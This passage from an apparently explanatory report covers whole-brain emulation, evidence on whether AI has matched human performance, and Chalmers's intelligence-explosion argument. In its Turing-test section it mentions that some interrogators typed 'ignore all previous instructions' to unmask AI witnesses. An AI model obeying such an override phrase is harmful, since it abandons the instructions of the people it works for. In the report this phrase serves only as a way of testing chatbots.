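The best-tested model of a whole brain is the one that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It gives each of 127,400 neurons a voltage v and an incoming signal g, which follow three rules:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g ← g + w, whenever a connected neuron spikes

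The incoming signal pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level over about 20 milliseconds (T). The signal fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ). Each spike from a connected neuron changes the signal by w, which is 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two cells. The change is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted each neuron's type from the microscope images. When the voltage rises from its resting level of −52 millivolts to −45, the neuron spikes, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

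Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number, the 0.275. They took the other settings from earlier studies of flies and the connections from the connectome. To test the model, they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. MN9 fired in all 100 runs. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one of 100, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

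They then compared the model with living flies. It predicted that activating 11 of 106 cell types would make MN9 fire. When the researchers activated each type with light, 10 of those 11 made flies extend their mouthparts, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 87 per cent, because most cell types have no effect. For the same reason, this screen inflates the most quoted result, that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiment. Without the screen, the figure is 84 per cent.

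Stronger evidence for the model comes from a surprising prediction. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to weak salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though they could not stop the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both points.

The model does fairly well against the minimal criteria. It has spiking neurons and a real connectome, and it includes about 91 per cent of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons, which meets the 90 per cent threshold but not the 95 per cent one. It falls short on cell types because it treats all neurons as identical except for whether they excite or inhibit others.

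### Why the wiring does not settle the behaviour

The model's mistakes point to what a connectome leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its mouthparts, but it did nothing in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a second neuron that normally inhibits a third, so its activity allows the feeding response. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second neuron had no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so Usnea probably works partly by releasing neuropeptides.

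A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons. As Mineault explains, it does not give their exact strength, how long a signal takes to cross, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Some of this may be recoverable from the images used to make the map. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. But ordinary electron microscope images show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and those largely determine how it responds.

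Chemical modulators such as dopamine change how whole circuits behave, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a full one. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but the diagram alone poorly predicted how activity spread when researchers stimulated the worm's neurons, partly because some signals travel outside synapses.

A map of a brain's connections at the moment of death also lacks the rules by which experience would have changed them. Without those rules, an emulation might keep old memories, if synapses store them, but could not form new ones. This matters more for mammals than for flies, whose brains are wired much alike from one animal to the next. Mineault notes that learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. The success of a simple model in flies is therefore weak evidence that one would work for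 a mouse.

Recordings could supply much of what the map lacks, but nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon. Zanichelli and colleagues instead propose collecting data on the wiring, chemistry and activity of the same individual worms, fish and flies, to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. Jonas and Kording already had the equivalent knowledge about transistors. Researchers would then apply what they had learned to mammals, where only the structure is available.

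### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a display of flickering neurons. In its announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, the company credited the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". A couple of days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

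Eon had connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers built from scans of real flies. The two run in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Next, Eon's software converts the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord into a command such as "forward", "left", "groom" or "feed". Controllers in the body model carry out the command, and the fly's new position changes what it senses.

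The claim of an upload failed because those controllers produced the walking. They had been trained in advance to coordinate the six legs, which some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do in a real fly. Eon's model did not include those neurons. A short script that made the fly groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by a group that promotes research on emulation, adds that even random signals would look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. The flickering neurons came from a separate model of the visual system, which had little influence on what the fly did. Realistic movement doesn't require a copied brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier virtual fly that walked and flew under the control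 of an ordinary neural network trained to imitate real flies.

Eon defended itself partly by saying that it had explained all this. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited the research it had built on. It compared the neurons it read to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It also accepted that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the demonstration did not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour. Andregg argued separately that uploading comes in degrees.

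The car comparison is a reasonable defence of the engineering, since real brains do send fairly general commands to the nerve cord, but it doesn't justify the word "upload". If a partial model counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body. To show more than that, Eon would have had to compare activity in its model with activity in living flies, and the video contained no such comparison.

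The male fly map set off a similar wave of demonstrations in September 2026, in which fly connectomes appeared to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault reports that the Beat Saber version's creator had trained it heavily on one track, and that it made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have done the task alone. Getting an unaltered connectome to run the whole loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

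### Mouse and human brains on supercomputers

Supercomputers already simulate larger brains, but part of the wiring in these models is invented. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the fastest supercomputers. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of several hundred compartments. The neuroscientist Anton Arkhipov, one of the team, told GeekWire that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, whereas models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

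The team built the cortex from general databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's. The model cannot learn, has no chemical modulators and receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov also cautioned to GeekWire that running a brain model does not prove that it is complete or that it behaves like a real brain.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Brain scans supplied the amount of grey matter in each of about 20,000 small blocks of tissue and the strength of the links between blocks. The program then drew the individual connections at random to fit those totals. The neurons are the same simple kind as in the fly model, and the synapses never change.

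The model therefore meets the minimal criteria for neuron count and timing but not for wiring. Its activity also does not yet match what brain scanners measure in people, though Feng and colleagues hope better models of blood flow will help close the gap. The model is good evidence that computers can handle simulations of this size, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could copy a person.

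### How much hardware an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for neurons modeled as points, and the high figures are for neurons modeled with five compartments. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the totals for a whole brain, assuming that a human neuron needs no more computation or memory than a mouse neuron.

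| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Speed needed | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Memory needed | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

One leading AI chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but storing the simulation in memory takes four to eight NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. Simulating a human brain would take a few hundred chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each for speed, but 4,500 to 9,000 for memory. Data centres of that size already exist.

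The web edition gives much higher speeds, 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a mouse and about 10¹⁹ for a human. The difference probably lies in how the program treats synapses. Such simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so 4 million FLOP/s per neuron allows only 400 operations in each step. That is too few to update thousands of synapses, so the lower estimate makes sense only if the program skips each synapse until a spike reaches it. The higher estimate allows 7,000 operations or more, enough to update every synapse at every step. Skipping idle synapses greatly reduces the computation, though less so when many neurons fire at once. Neuromorphic chips are designed to do this, but little of the brain-simulation software for GPUs supports it so far.

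Simulating more biological detail would require far more computing power. The Fugaku supercomputer sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for up to 32 seconds to produce one second of activity in 9 million neurons. Running that simulation in real time would therefore take up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. At the same level of detail, 86 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is several thousand times the upper figure in the table and close to the highest estimate that Carlsmith drew from studies of single neurons.

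Moving data limits these programs more than arithmetic does. Fugaku's 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was under 2 per cent of its peak, and CerebroSim used about 1 per cent of its nodes' peak speed. A spike is a tiny message that may have to reach thousands of places, each after its own delay. CerebroSim's messages averaged 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending the messages separately would use only about 4 per cent of a link's capacity, so Feng and colleagues bundled those going the same way and sent them early, while the simulated signals were still travelling between neurons.

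The memory wall makes the problem worse, and the links between chips have improved even more slowly than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the bandwidth of those links has grown 1.4-fold every two years, while peak computing speed has grown about threefold.

CerebroSim saved memory by generating its random connections from a rule instead of storing them, and it produced the same connections again whenever a neuron fired. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent. The method would not work for copying a person. A person's synapses follow no such rule and change with experience, so an emulation would have to store every synapse.

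### Costs and dates

According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that collecting the images for a complete mouse connectome would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. The trust estimated that proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, which is at least $100 per neuron.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the emulation report, projects that the cost could fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. It lists $1 billion for a mouse (about $14 per neuron) and $100 billion for a human (about $1.16 per neuron) as budgets that might be within reach. At today's $100 per neuron, a mouse would cost $7 billion and a human $8.6 trillion. The projection is bold, because the cost took nearly forty years to fall by a factor of 165 and would now have to fall a hundredfold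 in about five. It depends on AI taking over most of the proofreading. Results like PATHFINDER's make that plausible, but nobody has done it for a whole mammalian brain.

The same summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Eon is far more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. By Wellcome's figures, imaging one mouse brain in two years would take 50 microscopes, and the results would still need proofreading. Eon might sooner build a model with statistical wiring, like the one run on Fugaku, but that would not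 be a copy of a mouse's brain.

Recording brain activity is further behind than mapping. According to the summary, the ability to collect data on the brain has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If recording kept to that pace, researchers, who can film a million mouse neurons today, could film all 70 million in about 26 years and the 86 billion in a human brain in about 70. Growth may stop before then because light does not travel far through brain tissue. Emulating a human brain within a few decades therefore depends on working out how neurons behave from preserved tissue, which nobody has yet done for a whole brain of any size.

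## Whether machines have passed human performance

### The imitation game and the 2029 bet

Kurzweil tied his date of 2029 to a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. Turing argued that if interrogators can't reliably tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

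*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant his imitation game as an illustration. He described several versions of it. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took it as a definition of the problem and never thought of holding a contest. Practical contests became common only in the 1990s.

In 2002, Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake was $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.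 The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Even a perfect imitation would often fail the ranking rule. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would satisfy the rule in only 9 out of 16 trials. Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, so one unlucky trial wouldn't necessarily lose him the bet.

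### What language models have passed

The best evidence on the test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first results from which were released in 2025. The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The AI's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human, so 50 per cent means interrogators did no better than chance.

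Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

| AI system | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with online workers |
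|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73 per cent of its games overall when it used the persona, and in 36 per cent when it did not. The lower figure would still have satisfied Turing's forecast for 2000, which needed only 30 per cent, but it is well below the 50 per cent expected if interrogators could not tell the two apart.

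Jones and Bergen answer the possible objection that relying on a persona is a trick. They argue that avoiding obvious giveaways cannot be enough, because the model has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. They also admit that the people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Kapor could not object to the persona, because the bet's rules allow every candidate to invent a life history.

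A bigger problem for Kurzweil is that the test may no longer measure intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test instead measures how humanlike a witness seems. Kurzweil had assumed that a machine able to pass would already be far ahead of people in most fields. But when GPT-4.5 passed, the best models could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

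These games were also much easier for the machines than the bet would be. In 2026, Jones and Bergen added a 15-minute version with 205 online workers, in which GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Tripling the time didn't enable interrogators to identify the models reliably, and those who exchanged more messages did no better. But the interrogators split the 15 minutes between two witnesses, whereas the bet allows two hours with each. They were also members of the public with no special training, while Kapor's side will help choose the bet's judges. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and tests lasting hours to future work.

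Human speech is harder for machines to imitate than human writing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues classified 73 per cent of them correctly. AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent.

People therefore still dispute whether machines have passed "the" Turing test, as *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes. When supporters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said in 2014 that it had passed, Kurzweil rejected the claim and predicted a long run of doubtful ones. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030 at 85 per cent, in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

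### Open problems in mathematics

The Turing test compares machines with ordinary people, while famous open problems compare them with the best specialists, because everyone who has tried to solve these problems has failed.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. It held that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

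The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. It states that if such a function stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown the conjecture to be false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that people can check the counterexample very quickly but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

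On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is the standard estimate of it, then for large x

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

for some constant C. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It runs to 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

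Reports differed about whom to credit. Williams's title names a mathematician, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) names the machine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that a specialist with a machine can do what no specialist had done alone. The Erdős result is better evidence of what a machine can do with less help.

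Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and so far nobody can learn that from this proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

### How long a task machines can finish

A famous problem shows what AI can do at its best, but not what it can do routinely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that by the length of the tasks they complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

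P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and by the same curve it would succeed on only a fifth of four-hour tasks.

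*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, down from seven in the original paper. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

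The figure of 27 hours, more than three working days, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The model may finish much faster than a person, or fail on a ten-minute task of another kind. The people METR timed were often new to the problem, so an employee who knew the code might need less time. A 50 per cent success rate is useful only if somebody can easily tell the successes from the failures.

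### Research judgement

Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, using eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training text for a language model. The person or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

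The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

where both need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours to get there and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The "expert" on each problem was the best attempt by any of the people assigned to it, out of 24 with directly relevant experience.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the people. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, had scored 0.07. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so models have mainly got faster at reaching a good answer.

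Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models produced new ideas. They found no component missing from the published literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. They found none in the human experts' work either. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, so these results are weak evidence that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing a new method to improve results.

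The problems had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be chance. No experts attempted the harder version, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better.

### What people still do better

Even on TasteVal, people were better at recognising when a result was noise. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

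Machines fall further behind people on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which is easy to get for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a good research direction.

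Several tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that AI models' main weakness in research is choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. Anthropic compared models with experienced researchers at choosing between paired AI safety proposals. The researchers agreed with the test's answers about 77 per cent of the time and Fable 5 about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the researchers'.

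*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This method favours people because an excellent idea that nobody pursued scores nothing. Anthropic's test has a similar bias because it treats researchers' preferences as correct. The models do best on TasteVal, which scores experiments by how they turn out but also supplies the question.

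Long, loosely defined jobs are another gap. A year's work is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times METR's longest horizon. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. But unlike one long task with a checkable answer, a year in a job involves changing goals, dealing with colleagues and learning from mistakes that take months to show, and METR's figures measure little of this.

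People also learn from far less language than language models do, though children learn by seeing and touching as well, and evolution has already shaped their brains. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but it usually keeps nothing from them once the conversation ends.

Machines are furthest behind people in physical work, which is also the least well measured because all of these tests take place on a computer. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still do almost all of the world's nursing, plumbing, cleaning and building.

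### Whether the flood rose in Moravec's order

Moravec expected machines to match people last at physical movement and social interaction. So far he has been right about movement. Machines proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance before they could take over a cleaner's job. He thought this was because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

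He misplaced social interaction, at least in typed form. GPT-4.5 was winning five-minute conversations in 2025, a year before machines settled any of the three mathematical problems above. Machines also took much longer to match people at theorem proving than its position next to chess suggests. A program proved an open conjecture in algebra in 1996, but machines could not compete with leading mathematicians until thirty years later.

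The picture gives each skill a single height, but machines can manage an easy proof decades before a hard one. It also shows computing power as the only thing that raises the water. Language models learned from an enormous amount of written conversation, while robots have no comparable record of how it feels to grip a wet plate. The amount of data available and how easily a program can check success predict the order in which machines have recently acquired skills better than the evolutionary age of those skills does.

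### The forecasters' record

The date Good predicted has passed. The period Vinge predicted ends in 2030, and Moravec forecast that machines would be able to do everything people do by 2050.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions that he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two of 2009. He counted the entirely and essentially correct predictions as successes, which gives a success rate of 86 per cent.

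Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to check the same book's predictions. They found roughly as many right as wrong for 2009. In a second round, 34 volunteers rated more than half of 105 separate statements about 2019 as plainly false. Neither method is neutral, because Kurzweil marked his own work and the volunteers had to interpret vague sentences. But volunteers judged both sets of predictions, so the drop in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is probably real. Ten-year forecasts that extended existing trends did fairly well, while twenty-year forecasts did badly.

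The prediction that matters most here could still be right despite a poor average. Most AI researchers thought 2029 was far too early when Kurzweil chose it, but their own estimates have since moved towards his. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they report the year by which researchers think this is as likely as not.

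| Survey | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The median forecast date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. The last of these surveys, of 2,778 researchers, took place three years before the mathematical results of 2026, so its forecast is probably out of date too.

Some specialist forecasters now give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They consider this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Three months earlier, the group's most optimistic member had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. These forecasts come from one small team and cover only one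 profession.

### Which people, and at which tasks

Machines are clearly better than the average person at most work that consists of reading, writing, calculating or programming, but they are still far worse at some physical tasks, such as making a bed. They can do some research mathematics, which hardly anyone can do at all. In short typed conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they did the people it competed with.

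Whether machines outperform the best specialists varies even within a single field. Machines have settled problems that generations of mathematicians could not solve, but a mathematician guided the most famous of those proofs, and it still lacks an explanation that people can read. In AI research, the best model ran experiments more efficiently than experts did, but METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful.

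Machines have not surpassed humans at every task. Nor have they met Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which leaves out physical tasks. Even the every-task standard is ambiguous. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, the median answer was 2047. When they asked about automating every *occupation*, it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, and the 69-year gap comes mostly from the wording.

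Good's argument for an intelligence explosion could apply before either date, because it requires only that machines surpass people at designing machines. People could still be doing other work, such as making beds.

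## Whether machines that match people would improve themselves far beyond them

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, since people had designed it. Its successors would do the same, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". But he did not say how large each improvement would be, and a series of ever smaller improvements can continue forever and still add up to only a small gain.

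### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

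1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI before long, by which Chalmers means within centuries.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

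Chalmers argues that people should eventually be able to build machines that match human intelligence, because the brain is a machine that they could emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Whether AI can go far beyond human intelligence depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation alone is not extendible, because a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent than the original brain. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible. Today's AI comes from training, which developers have improved every year, so his premise that the first AI will come from an extendible method looks strong.

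Amplification is the hardest to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

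Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is some evidence about differences within the human range, but weak evidence of what happens dozens of steps beyond it.

### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

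Machines could speed up research enormously without being cleverer than people, for example by running the same mind faster. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky that assumes computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. That is physically impossible, and the time needed to build chip plants would limit progress long before then.

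Running more copies of a trained model is another way to get more research done. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed this kind of rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. But if many of the copies tried the same ideas, ten thousand of them would do less than ten thousand times as much research as one.

Making machines faster or copying them doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, which concerns only the design of better minds. Chalmers argues that even if design improvements shrink, a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an explosion. That seems right for any research a capable person could finish with enough time. But the combination wouldn't produce AI++, since a dog's mind run at high speed, in Vinge's example, would still be a dog's mind.

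### A model of the feedback

Economists who study growth use an equation that makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the level of a technology, here AI itself, and L the amount of research labour that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ

where c sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make research easier and negative if they leave only the hard problems. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

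While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If machines do it instead, and the labour they supply rises in proportion to A, then suitable units make L equal to A and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(φ + λ)

When φ + λ equals 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. When the sum is above 1, that percentage keeps rising, and A eventually grows faster than any exponential. When the sum is below 1, the percentage falls.

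Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows by 20 per cent a year, so c is 0.2. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the sum is 1.5 and

A = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)²

With φ = −0.5 and λ = 1, the sum is 0.5 and

A = (1 + 0.1t)²

The table gives the number of years until A reaches each level, with the exponential case for comparison.

| Level of A | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
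| 4 | 10 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 306 | 34.5 | 9.7 |

With a sum of 1.5, A would become infinite after ten years. In practice, a shortage of energy, chips or possible improvements would stop its growth earlier, at a level the equation can't predict. With a sum of 0.5, machines do all the research and keep improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so full automation of research is not enough for an explosion.

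### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

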